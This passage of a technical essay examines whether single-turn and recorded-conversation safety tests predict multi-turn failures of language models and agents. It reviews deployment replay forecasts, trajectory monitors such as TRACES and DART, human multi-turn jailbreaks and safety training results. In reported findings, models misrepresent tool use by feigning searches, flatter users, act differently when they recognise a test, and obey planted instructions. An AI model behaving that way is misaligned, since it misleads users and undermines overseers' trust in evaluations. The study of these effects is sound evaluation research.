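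Anthropic first reported a score of 70% for Opus 4.5 on recorded conversations, which would have put it behind Sonnet 4.5. In the February 2026 system card (safety test report) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic explains that this score came from an earlier version of Opus 4.5. The later version scored 21 points higher, so the recorded test can evidently detect a large difference between two versions of one model. But without the earlier version's score on simulated conversations, the rise doesn't show whether the model also improved over a whole conversation.

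In the system card, Opus 4.6 has the best single-message score of four models (99.75%) but scores only 82% on simulated conversations, below Opus 4.5 (86%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (90%). The margins of error are 9 to 12 points, which means the order could be due to chance and suggests about 50 conversations per model. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's guide for outside researchers, recommends at least 100 distinct items for a complex multi-turn test and 1,000 for a simpler single-turn one. On recorded conversations, Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its lead over Opus 4.5 was within the margin of error.

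Recorded and simulated conversations gave very different results for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In simulated conversations of dozens of exchanges, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1, where lower is better. But when Anthropic asked the three newer models to continue older conversations, they corrected course appropriately only 10%, 16.5% and 37% of the time, respectively. Anthropic attributes this partly to a trade-off between warmth and pushback, and says that it trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more. Anthropic hadn't selected these conversations for bad earlier responses. If some needed little correction, a low score would be weak evidence of a problem.

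### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

Anthropic's recorded conversations are a selected sample, so the scores can't show how often a model would fail in ordinary use. A random sample of traffic can show this, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, uses one. The team replayed de-identified ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI models that were about to be released or had recently come out. They picked user messages at random, kept the conversation up to and including each one, and had the newer model write the next response. A language-model judge then checked the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, the team used the same judge to measure how often the model showed each kind in real traffic.

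The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. Here are the failures per 100,000 responses for ten of the 20 categories.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
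| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

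Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the true rate. The other five were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a safety test. The true rate was 21 times the forecast in the worst case, calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across all categories and three releases. A high correlation is easy to get because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. The team's planned statistical test also found no overall advantage for the forecasts over assuming no change.

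Replay did better where behaviour had changed. Its forecast was closer to the actual rate than GPT-5.2's old rate was in eight of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer doesn't know in advance which categories will move, so the replay forecast can't simply replace the old rate.

Replay also predicted the direction of large changes well. The team compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a standard test made from real prompts that had previously caused failures. Across three successive releases, categories covered by both tests changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in seven. With smaller changes included, the scores were 20 and 16 out of 27. This is better evidence about changes between versions than Cisco's single comparison of Grok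 with reasoning on and off, but it concerns ordinary users rather than determined attackers.

Replayed conversations also look more like real use than artificial tests do, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Among conversations involving GPT-5.2, a separate classifier labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the material in every group of conventional evaluations as tests.

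Even an accurate forecast of this kind doesn't give the probability that a conversation contains a failure, because it counts failures per response. At the harassment rate of 63.4 per 100,000 responses, and with ten turns in every conversation, 0.63% of conversations contain a failure if each failure occurs in a different conversation, but only 0.13% do if failures occur five to a conversation. A developer would need to follow conversations from start to end to tell which case applies.

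Replay is also likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it. In its account of the method, OpenAI says it has begun using replay in safety reviews before release, alongside targeted tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

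### One response from an agent

For an agent, the response after the cut may involve hundreds of tool calls, so the tester may have to call the model many times to score one response. The tester also has to supply the results of those tool calls. This is hard because the original files may have changed since the recording, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to detect. Developers already worry about testing with live access, and Anthropic has temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

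Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 recorded runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI staff. They gave the imitator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it, where guessing would give 50%. The simulation can be convincing, but it takes far more resources than a single reply to a chat message.

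### Histories that another model wrote

The main weakness of the recorded-prefix test is that the earlier responses came from another model. Let $D_Y$ be the distribution of histories that an old model $Y$ produces with its users, and let $f_X(h)$ be the probability that a new model $X$ fails when it continues history $h$. The test measures the average of $f_X(h)$ over $D_Y$, but the relevant average after release is over $D_X$, the distribution of histories that $X$ produces with its users. These averages can differ even with a perfect judge and a huge sample.

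A test that starts from an old model's conversations can overestimate or underestimate how often a new model fails. Suppose the old model often gave partial answers to dangerous questions, and the new one refuses at the start. The test will put the new model in compromised conversations that it would rarely reach by itself. Now suppose the new model is unusually friendly, and this leads users into a dependent relationship by turn 20. The old model's conversations may contain no such history, in which case the test won't show how the new model behaves once users depend on it.

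Williams and colleagues measured part of this effect. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2 and, separately, conversations from its own release. The choice of history changed the estimated rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. Most of the larger errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from differences between the replay system and the live product. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

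That is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and most users weren't trying to break them. The team warns that its results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in model capabilities. Its test on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, gives some idea of the effect of a bigger mismatch. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent traffic to 2.44, and the forecasts identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat users also made different requests from those in recent traffic, so the older models' replies may explain only part of the loss in accuracy.

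In principle, a tester could correct for the borrowed history by giving more weight to conversations that the new model would have been likely to produce. For a test at turn $t$, the weight would be

$$w=\prod_{i=1}^{t-1}\frac{P_X(a_i\mid h_i)}{P_Y(a_i\mid h_i)},$$

where $a_i$ is the recorded response at turn $i$ and $h_i$ is everything before it. The user's messages cancel out if users react only to the text they see. But the weights soon become useless. If the new model gives each word of a 200-word response a probability 5% lower than the old model did, the weight for that response alone is $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 29,000. A few conversations with much larger weights would then decide the whole result.

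### How small errors accumulate

A well-known result in imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert from recordings, shows how severe this problem can become. Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ per step when tested on the expert's recorded states, and each bad step adds one unit of loss. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that over $T$ steps the learner's total loss can exceed the expert's by an amount on the order of $T^2\epsilon$. If mistakes stayed isolated, the extra loss would be only about $T\epsilon$.

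The extra factor of $T$ arises because one mistake can lead to many more. The learner has about $T$ chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about $\epsilon$. That mistake can put it in a state the expert never visited, where its measured error rate no longer applies. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong, making up to $T$ more mistakes.

With an error rate of 1% per turn, isolated mistakes would produce an average of 0.1 bad responses in ten turns and 0.2 in twenty. If the model never recovers from its first mistake, the averages are 0.53 and 1.97, so doubling the length of the conversation nearly quadruples the average number of bad responses.

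The squared term applies to the number of bad steps, not to the chance that a trajectory contains at least one, which is the target outcome here. Until its first mistake, a learner that copies the expert is still in states the expert would visit, so the chance of any mistake in $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$. Compounding matters more when the outcome of interest is how much harm a conversation does after it goes wrong.

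How fast mistakes accumulate then depends on recovery, which Anthropic's self-harm test measures. If a model has the same probability $r$ of recovering at each turn after a lapse, the lapse lasts for $1/r$ responses on average. Anthropic's scores on this test would imply about 2.8 bad responses per lapse for Opus 4.1 and 1.1 for Opus 4.5. This assumes that a model recovers from its own mistakes as readily as from those of older Claude models, and that recovery doesn't get harder as a bad conversation continues. There is no evidence yet for either assumption, but a tester could check both by cutting off the new model's own failed conversations at successive turns.

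### The same problem in driving

Self-driving car researchers have compared recorded-state tests with full runs for years. In an open-loop test, the system sees a recording of a human driver's journey and proposes what to do next. Testers score the proposal, often by its distance from what the human did, but the car in the recording never follows it. In a closed-loop test, the system drives in a simulator and must deal with the results of its own actions.

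Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that a model's error on recorded data doesn't necessarily correlate with how well it drives. Two models with identical error can drive very differently. For example, if two cars each drift ten centimetres at every step, the one that alternates between left and right stays in its lane, but the one that always drifts left soon leaves the road.

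Codevilla and colleagues also found that choosing the recordings and error measure better significantly improved the correlation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (May 2026) supports the point about measurement. Across seven methods, it found no correlation between distance from the human's path and closed-loop performance. A score that accounts for safety did correlate with closed-loop performance, but some methods ranked differently on the two because of a trade-off between driving safely and making progress.

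The safety-aware score comes from *NAVSIM* (2024), a test in which the system plans once from a recorded scene and a simulator follows the plan for a few seconds. The score is based on factors such as collisions, progress and comfort. Across five types of planner, it tracked closed-loop results more closely than an older open-loop score did. Agreement improved when the researchers shortened the closed-loop run from 15 seconds to 4, close to the length of the single plan. A recorded-prefix test may similarly predict failure in the next turn or two much better than failure 20 turns later.

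NAVSIM's original test still starts from the human driver's position, so it can't show how well a car recovers from its own mistakes. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds artificial scenes near the recorded ones to address this. The system first plans from the recording, then faces follow-up scenes that depend on how it behaved, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes. If the first plan would have left the car too far to one side, the test can check whether the system steers back. This gives researchers some information about recovery without running the whole drive.

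Researchers haven't settled how far recorded data can replace driving. Seven years after Codevilla and colleagues' paper, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes it as unclear whether current offline tests adequately reflect performance on the road, and notes that researchers have rarely studied the question beyond simple settings.

### Where conversation differs

Research on driving gives good reasons to distrust a one-step score, but its numbers can't be transferred to language models. Competent drivers on the same road follow fairly similar paths, whereas two safe models can answer the same message in completely different words. A model can therefore leave the recorded conversation at turn one without making a mistake. Ross and Bagnell's argument assumes that a learner stays in the expert's states until it errs, and without that assumption even the bound of $T\epsilon$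 on the chance of a first mistake fails.

The recorded responses don't always come from an expert. In the self-harm conversations, they came from Anthropic's older models, which had sometimes behaved badly, so a new model would fail by copying that behavior. A high score on these conversations shows that the new model departs from the recording when it should.

Nearby states are also harder to construct for conversations. A researcher can move a simulated car half a metre to the left and calculate what its cameras would see, but conversations have no comparable measure of distance. Changing one word of an earlier response might make no difference, or it might turn a refusal into consent. A tester could have the new model rewrite the earlier responses, but the user's next message replied to the old ones and might no longer make sense.

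The other participants also matter more in a conversation than in driving, because an attacker can read each refusal and change tactics. In the NAVSIM experiments, making the surrounding cars react to the system's driving had little effect on the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores.

According to the newspaper Business Standard, Anthropic's November 2026 recommendations on safety evaluation favor using an AI model that plays the user and reacts to each response over relying entirely on conversations written in advance. A model fails if any response in the simulated conversation is inappropriate, which matches multi-turn safety failure better than a score for one response does. Anthropic also distinguishes tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change caused a difference. To test a change with recorded conversations, a developer should give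 exactly the same histories to the model before and after the change, but the change may also alter which histories arise in use.

A simulated user may not write or persist as a real person would. In its well-being guide, Anthropic asks researchers to state these differences and to check their simulations against real use where they can. In a recorded conversation, the user's words are real, but the user can't react to the new model's responses. If a new model does well on recorded conversations and badly with a simulated user, the tester can cut each failed simulation just before the first bad response and have the model generate the next response several times. A high failure rate would mean that the model had reached a dangerous state missing from the recordings, while a low one would suggest that the original failure was partly bad luck.

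## Predictors trained on whole trajectories

A recorded-prefix test scores a model's next response but does not show how the conversation would end. Some researchers have tried to predict the ending by training a predictor on finished trajectories labeled safe or unsafe. The predictor then estimates the outcome from a single step, an unfinished trajectory or a model's internal state. This is distillation in the strict sense, which the practitioner's memo left as an open question.

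A predictor trained on whole trajectories could flag a running trajectory that is heading for harm, or it could estimate a new model's failure rate before anyone tests it on full trajectories. Only the estimate would replace multi-turn testing, but most work so far is on flagging running trajectories.

### One label for many steps

In *TRACES*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a warning system for agents. Labels usually cover a whole trajectory, so the system has to learn which steps are dangerous without labels for individual steps.

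TRACES starts with an observer, a language model that reads the trajectory but takes no part in the task. At each of the agent's actions, TRACES extracts the observer's hidden representation, a list of numbers that encodes what the observer has read. The observer was either Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-4B, used without retraining.

A small network then compresses each representation and measures how well it matches each of eight recurring patterns, which the network learned without safety labels. In one of these patterns, a tool returns an irrelevant web page and the agent continues anyway. Of the steps that matched it best, 96.7% came from unsafe trajectories.

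The compressed representation, the pattern matches and the change since the previous step make up the features $x_t$. A second network reads them in order, keeps a running summary, and after each step estimates the probability that the trajectory will turn out unsafe:

$$q_t=P(\text{unsafe}\mid x_1,\ldots,x_t).$$

The loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce, turns the single label into a target for every step. In a safe trajectory, it penalises a high estimate at any point. In an unsafe one, it penalises a low estimate with a weight that grows over time:

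$$w_t=\left[\max\left(0,\frac{t/T-\rho}{1-\rho}\right)\right]^{\gamma}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $\rho$ is the share of the trajectory that passes before the label starts to count, and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight rises. With $\rho=0.5$ and $\gamma=1$, the first five steps of a ten-step trajectory have no weight, the sixth has weight 0.2, and the last has weight 1. Two other terms reward a correct final estimate and a rise in risk between early and late steps.

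### How early the warnings come

The main test used ATBench, a set of 1,000 artificial tool-using trajectories that average nine turns, half of them unsafe. Li and colleagues held back 200 trajectories for testing, and their percentages imply that 99 of these were unsafe and 101 safe. The table compares the full system with three altered versions, all with Llama as the observer. A warning counts as early if it comes before the last step. The false-warning rates are calculated from the published precision figures. The last column is the chance that a random unsafe trajectory scores higher than a random safe one, averaged over readings taken 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through.

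| Version | Unsafe, caught by the end | Unsafe, caught early | Safe, flagged early | Unsafe scored above safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TRACES | 91.9% | 41.4% | 13% | 77.9% |
| No loss on unfinished trajectories | 76.8% | 33.3% | 13% | 71.0% |
| Final label applied equally to every step | 96.0% | 86.9% | 65% | 74.2% |
| Steps scored separately | 61.6% | 23.2% | 1% | 76.1% |

Applying the final label to every step produced far more early warnings, but mostly by flagging everything, including two-thirds of the safe trajectories.

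The full system caught 91 of the 99 unsafe trajectories, but it caught at least 50 of those 91 only at the last step. An early warning may come just one step before the end. In one example, the system warned at the sixth of ten actions, when the agent logged personal details in a customer database. The agent later made a purchase that the user hadn't confirmed.

The false warnings would matter more in ordinary use, where unsafe trajectories are rarer. If 1% of trajectories were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about 97% of early warnings would be false.

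The fairest comparison is with the method from *AgentDoG* (2026), a Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory project that fine-tunes language models to judge the text of whole agent trajectories. Li and colleagues trained a version of it on the same data. With Llama, this version gave early warnings for 54.5% of the unsafe trajectories, more than TRACES did. By the end, it had wrongly flagged 9 of the 101 safe trajectories, compared with 21 for TRACES, but had missed 26 of the unsafe ones, compared with 8 for TRACES. TRACES was better at ranking unfinished trajectories by risk, scoring 78% with Llama and 82% with Qwen, compared with 63% for the best AgentDoG version.

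TRACES also led on ASSEBench, another collection of agent records. With Llama as the observer, it ranked unfinished trajectories correctly 80% of the time on the safety part and 97% on the security part.

These results may look better than they should, because the ATBench trajectories are artificial. *AgentDoG* describes a pipeline in which a planner decides whether a trajectory will end safely before another component writes it. The opening steps could therefore contain traces of the planned ending that a real trajectory wouldn't have. The irrelevant web pages may also be a quirk of the simulated tools.

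### Judging each turn separately

AgentDoG defines a trajectory as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. This seems to allow a simpler method, in which a tester judges each turn separately and flags the trajectory if any turn fails. A perfect judge that saw everything before each turn would get the same answer this way as by judging the whole trajectory at once.

Real judges make mistakes, and a rule that flags a trajectory whenever the judge flags any one turn accumulates false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe turns and its errors are independent, the rule will flag 37% of safe nine-turn trajectories. To keep that figure at 5%, the judge could flag only about 0.6% of safe turns.

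A judge that sees each turn in isolation can also mistake a safe trajectory for an unsafe one. ATBench counts a trajectory as safe if the agent encounters a malicious instruction and ignores it. The tool result that contains the instruction looks dangerous by itself, and only the agent's next action shows that it ignored the instruction.

The last row of the table gives some evidence of how much reading the steps in order helps. It shows a version of TRACES that scores each step separately and combines the highest scores. This version caught far fewer unsafe trajectories than the full system, which Li and colleagues take as proof that scoring steps separately misses risks that build up. But it also wrongly flagged fewer safe trajectories by the end (8 instead of 21), so a stricter threshold explains part of the difference. On the ranking measure, which doesn't depend on a threshold, it almost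 matched the full system on ATBench (76% against 78%) but fell well short on ASSEBench's safety part (65% against 80%). Each step's features can also reflect earlier context, so a judge that saw only one step at a time might do worse.

Judging safety is hard even with the whole trajectory available. In ATBench, four language models reviewed the complete records of 500 trajectories and disagreed about whether 227 were safe. Human experts had to settle those cases, so some of the labels a predictor learns from are difficult judgments.

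### A safety direction inside the agent

TRACES analyses the agent's behaviour through a separate model, while DART, the monitor described in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, analyses the agent's own hidden representations.

After each new message or tool result, DART records the agent's state $h$. The change $\delta_i=h_{i+1}-h_i$ measures how far that piece of context moved the agent. To find a safety direction $u$, the team takes the average change in harmful runs and subtracts the average change in harmless ones. Each model needs its own direction because models differ in size and internal structure. DART then adds up how far the agent has moved along $u$:

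$$A_t=\sum_{i\le t}\delta_i\cdot u=(h_{t+1}-h_0)\cdot u.$$

The intermediate states cancel, so the total depends only on the starting state and the current one. A tester with a recorded conversation could calculate it without regenerating the earlier responses.

The total works poorly if ordinary turns also move the agent along $u$. Suppose each harmful turn adds 10 and each ordinary turn subtracts 4. Seven harmful turns total 70, but two harmful turns and five ordinary ones total zero. To reduce this problem, the team removed from $u$ the average movement of harmless runs and the main ways harmless runs differ from one another. Most of what they removed reflected how far the conversation had gone, whether the text came from a user or a tool, and which tool it was.

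The team set the alarm threshold so that about 10% of a separate set of harmless runs would exceed it. They tested six open-weight models on 40 harmful and 40 harmless runs from MT-AgentRisk, and the same number of each from ASEval, the study's benchmark of planted instructions. In MT-AgentRisk's harmful runs, every turn advances the harm.

| Model | MT-AgentRisk: caught | MT-AgentRisk: false alarms | ASEval: caught | ASEval: false alarms |
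|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 5% | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 5% | 75% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 100% | 28% | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 17% | 85% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 17% | 78% | 0% |

DART caught every attack when all turns carried the harmful signal and an average of 75% when about a quarter did. Without the correction for ordinary turns, it caught only 7% to 40% of the ASEval attacks. The two benchmarks use different kinds of attack, so the gap between them isn't due only to the share of turns carrying the signal.

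The ASEval detection rates are somewhat inflated, because 13% to 16% of the alarms came before the first planted instruction arrived. There were no false alarms in the 40 harmless runs per model, but that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

In a further experiment, the direction seemed to detect mostly whether an instruction had been planted. On Qwen3-8B, DART flagged 100% of malicious planted instructions and 98% of harmless ones in the same format. Some information about harm remained, since the team could still separate malicious goals from harmless ones when the format was fixed. DART did much worse when the harm came from the agent's own decisions, with no planted instruction and no split task. For the more capable models, harmful behaviour then scored higher than safe behaviour only 65% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

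### From a warning to a failure rate

DART detects that an attack is under way whether or not the model complies, so its detection rate doesn't measure how often the model fails. It flagged every MT-AgentRisk attack, even though the six models refused an average of 16% of them with no defence in place.

DART is still useful as a safeguard. When an alarm triggered a written reminder to the agent, the success rate of MT-AgentRisk attacks fell from 84% to 25%. But DART needs a trajectory in progress, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to know the failure rate without running trajectories.

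TRACES learns from outcomes, so its scores could in principle produce a failure rate. If the scores are calibrated (for example, 30% of the trajectories with a score of 0.3 turn out unsafe), their average at any step equals the overall rate:

$$E[q_t]=P(\text{unsafe}).$$

A tester could then run only the first 40% of each trajectory and average the scores. The trajectories would still have to come from the new model, and small errors in the scores could be larger than a low failure rate. At the end of the ATBench trajectories, TRACES flagged 56% as unsafe, when the true figure was 49.5%. If the true failure rate were 1% and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 21.5%.

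Another experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to a single-turn test. They took recorded prefixes, had Qwen3-4B write several possible next actions for each, and used TRACES to score every action. They then fine-tuned the model to prefer the low-risk actions. GPT-5.2 rated 18% of the fine-tuned model's next actions unsafe, compared with 22% before fine-tuning. A tester could score a new model in the same way, with one action per prefix. But the benchmarks have no working environment for continuing the task, so Li and colleagues couldn't test whether safer next actions led to fewer harmful endings.

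### Ranking models without generating text

*N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to rank whole models without having them generate any text. The method feeds a model recorded conversations and reads its hidden representations just before each point where the model would respond.

The method uses four sets of conversations: ordinary ones ($B$), jailbreak attempts ($J$), the same attempts with the model's replies replaced by refusals ($R$), and plain harmful requests ($P$). The ordinary conversations define a normal region for the model's representations. For every conversation, the method then measures the angle at which the representations move relative to that region. To compare two sets at stage $s$ of a conversation, it calculates $D_s$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their angles, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The model's safety score is

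$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\sum_s D_s(J,B)}{\sum_s D_s(P,B)}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\min_s D_s(J,R)}{\max_s D_s(J,R)}.$$

The first half is high if the model's internal state separates jailbreaks from ordinary conversation about as clearly as it separates plain harmful requests, or more clearly. The second half is high if jailbreaks stay distinct from refusals throughout the conversation.

Lin and colleagues claim that the score closely reproduces the safety rankings from red-teaming, for over 40 models and 20 attack strategies, at less than 1% of the cost. They support this with charts and significance tests, but their discussion gives no overall coefficient for the agreement. The Spearman correlations they report, from about 0.70 to 0.97, compare the score with itself when the conversations or sample size change. These correlations show that the score is fairly stable, but they don't show that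 it predicts attack results.

The paper's appendix lists two component scores and an overall safety result for each model, which allows a rough check. Across the 33 models with complete entries, the average of the two components has a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with the overall result, which could easily be chance. Llama 3 8B Instruct has the lowest component average but the third-best safety result. The column labels don't match the formula exactly, so this average may not be the score used in the charts, which mostly compare models within a family. Still, the low correlation is weak support for using the score to rank models from different families.

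The same appendix includes results for requests with no attack applied, which resemble Beyer and colleagues' plain requests. These results have a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the overall result. That figure may be slightly inflated if the overall result includes these requests, but testing the model with them seems to predict the overall result better here than reading its representations does.

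Judging by their names, all 21 red-teaming tests score single prompts, while the method takes recorded multi-turn jailbreaks as input. Even a perfect correlation would therefore show only that multi-turn recordings can predict single-turn results, whereas a quick single-turn test needs to predict multi-turn failures.

The claimed saving in tokens (words or parts of words) also depends on an unusual way of counting. Lin and colleagues count each pass through the model as one token, however long the input is, but count every token that the red-teaming models generate. The saving in running time is more believable, because the method needs no attacker, judge or generated responses. However, it needs recorded attacks, and the comparison doesn't count the work of producing them.

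The representations may be more useful for tracking one model through training. When the team fine-tuned a model to prefer harmful responses, the separation between sets of conversations changed before the refusal rate did in about 76% of runs. But the separation gave little warning of unsafe responses, because their share changed at roughly the same time.

### Access and unfamiliar tasks

DART and N-GLARE need access to the internal states of the model they assess, so outsiders can't use them on a closed commercial model. The embedding attack has the same limit. TRACES needs access only to its observer, and AgentDoG takes text as input, so both can assess a closed agent from a log of its actions.

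How well all these predictors work depends on how closely new tasks resemble their training data. When Li and colleagues trained TRACES only on ATBench and tested it on ASSEBench, it still caught most unsafe trajectories, but it ranked unfinished ones less well than a version trained on ASSEBench. Their AgentDoG version transferred well to the safety part of ASSEBench but got worse on all five measures on the security part.

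DART's underlying signal transferred well between sets of tools when the type of attack stayed the same. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, the team fitted the direction on three sets of tools and tested it on the fourth. Harmful changes outscored harmless ones 92.5% of the time on average. On records without planted instructions, this figure ranged across held-out subjects from 61% for connected devices to 96% for finance. In a test on attacks split across ordinary conversation, an uncorrected version of the monitor caught at least 92% of successful attacks on five models but only 14% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a failure that testing on the other five would not have revealed.

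The errors in *TRACES* suggest what goes wrong on unfamiliar tasks. The system raised a false alarm when an agent looked up a payee to verify an invoice, probably because payments and access credentials often appear in unsafe trajectories. In another case, a user told an agent to ignore its credit limits, and the agent ran up costs through a long series of individually ordinary tool calls. The risk score stayed low throughout, even though a trajectory-level predictor is supposed to catch harm that builds up over many harmless-looking steps.

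## Whether a proxy still holds after safety training and for new models

Developers most want to use a proxy on models built after it was validated. These models have often been trained to score better on similar tests. For the proxy to meet Prentice's criterion, that training must improve safety in whole conversations by as much as the single-turn score implies.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red-teamers attacked four defences built on Llama 3 8B. For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three people made separate attempts of at most 30 minutes. The team also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences, and people's success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than the combined rate of those attacks. Against the fourth defence, Cygnet, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests, although its developers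 had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than a related defence called RR, but people broke Cygnet more often than RR.

The comparison changed both the attacker, from software to people, and the attack, from single prompts to conversations, and the Cygnet developers' figures came from a different setup. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, but nobody asked the red-teamers to try using a single turn, which Li and colleagues suggest as a follow-up. Their results show that a near-zero automated score did not guarantee safety against skilled people, but they don't show how much of the difference came from the extra turns.

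### Nine versions of one model

*SaFeR-Steer* reports more of the data that Prentice's criterion requires. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, and compared versions trained in eight ways. Six used existing methods based on single-turn data. The other two used 12,934 multi-turn dialogues, and one of these (the full SaFeR-Steer method) added reinforcement learning against an attacker that adapts to the model's replies. The results below are for the larger of two model sizes.

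| Training | Single-turn safety pass rate | Multi-turn safety pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF-V | 45.3% | 17.7% |
| GRLHF-V | 54.5% | 19.5% |
| None (original model) | 56.2% | 24.7% |
| MMDPO | 67.9% | 26.5% |
| SaFeR-VLM | 74.5% | 55.2% |
| SPA-VL | 77.1% | 37.3% |
| TIS | 82.5% | 36.7% |
| Multi-turn dialogues only | 83.6% | 50.3% |
| Full SaFeR-Steer | 87.9% | 64.9% |

The single-turn test usually predicted whether the multi-turn pass rate would rise or fall. Across both model sizes, the two pass rates moved in the same direction in 15 of 16 cases, and in the exception the multi-turn rate barely changed. The rank correlation across the eight trained versions is 0.83 for the larger model and 0.90 for the smaller one. Because every version of a given size started from the same model, these figures reflect the effects of training, not differences between companies. Beyer and colleagues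 found a similar pattern across training checkpoints, though for attacks on single prompts.

The single-turn test was much worse at predicting the size of the change. MMDPO raised the single-turn rate by 12 points and the multi-turn rate by only 2, while SaFeR-VLM raised them by 18 and 31. Prentice's condition therefore fails here, because knowing which method a developer used would improve a forecast based on the single-turn score alone. The single-turn test also misranked the methods that scored best on it, which are the ones a developer would most likely be choosing between. At both model sizes, SaFeR-VLM, SPA-VL and TIS ranked in the reverse order on the multi-turn test.

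Much of the drop from the first column to the second, which the researchers describe as a collapse of safety in conversation, could come from counting more turns. A single response passes only with the judge's top mark of 3, and a conversation passes if its marks average at least 2.8. A model with an independent 82.5% chance of the top mark at each turn would earn it on all six turns of a conversation only 32% of the time. TIS passed 36.7% of conversations, which averaged just over six turns. The drop alone is therefore weak evidence that a longer history makes each response less safe. The differences between methods are better evidence that the single-turn score leaves something out.

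### Failure by turn, before and after training

The survival results in *SaFeR-Steer* include the risk of failure in later turns, which a first-turn score can't measure. With the full method, the estimated share of dialogues still safe after eight turns rose from 6% to 68% for the smaller model and from 13% to 71% for the larger one. If the risk were the same at every turn, these totals would mean it fell from about 30% to 5% per turn for the smaller model and from about 23% to 4% for the larger one.

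Some of those failures were harmless, because the judge gives a bare refusal a score of 0, which is below the cut-off of 2. Survival to turn ten still rose from 9% to 80% when only negative scores, which mean that the response gave some risky help, counted as failures.

A test on the SafeMT benchmark shows how the benefit changed with the length of the dialogue.

| Turns in dialogue | ASR before training | ASR after training | Reduction |
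|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.6% | 6.2% | 76% |
| 4 | 41.9% | 16.7% | 60% |
| 6 | 38.4% | 17.7% | 54% |
| 8 | 33.5% | 20.8% | 38% |

These are failure rates for dialogues of different lengths, not hazards at successive turns, and the longer dialogues may also differ in content. Even so, a developer who tested only two-turn dialogues would have expected twice the reduction that the training achieved at eight turns. The results cover only the smaller model.

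Scoring only the last response would also have been misleading. On the researchers' own benchmark, the training cut the share of the smaller model's dialogues with an unsafe final response from 55.7% to 2.6%, but the share with an unsafe response at any turn fell only from 82.1% to 32.2%. A recorded-prefix test placed at the final turn could likewise miss failures at earlier turns.

### Single-turn training that carries over

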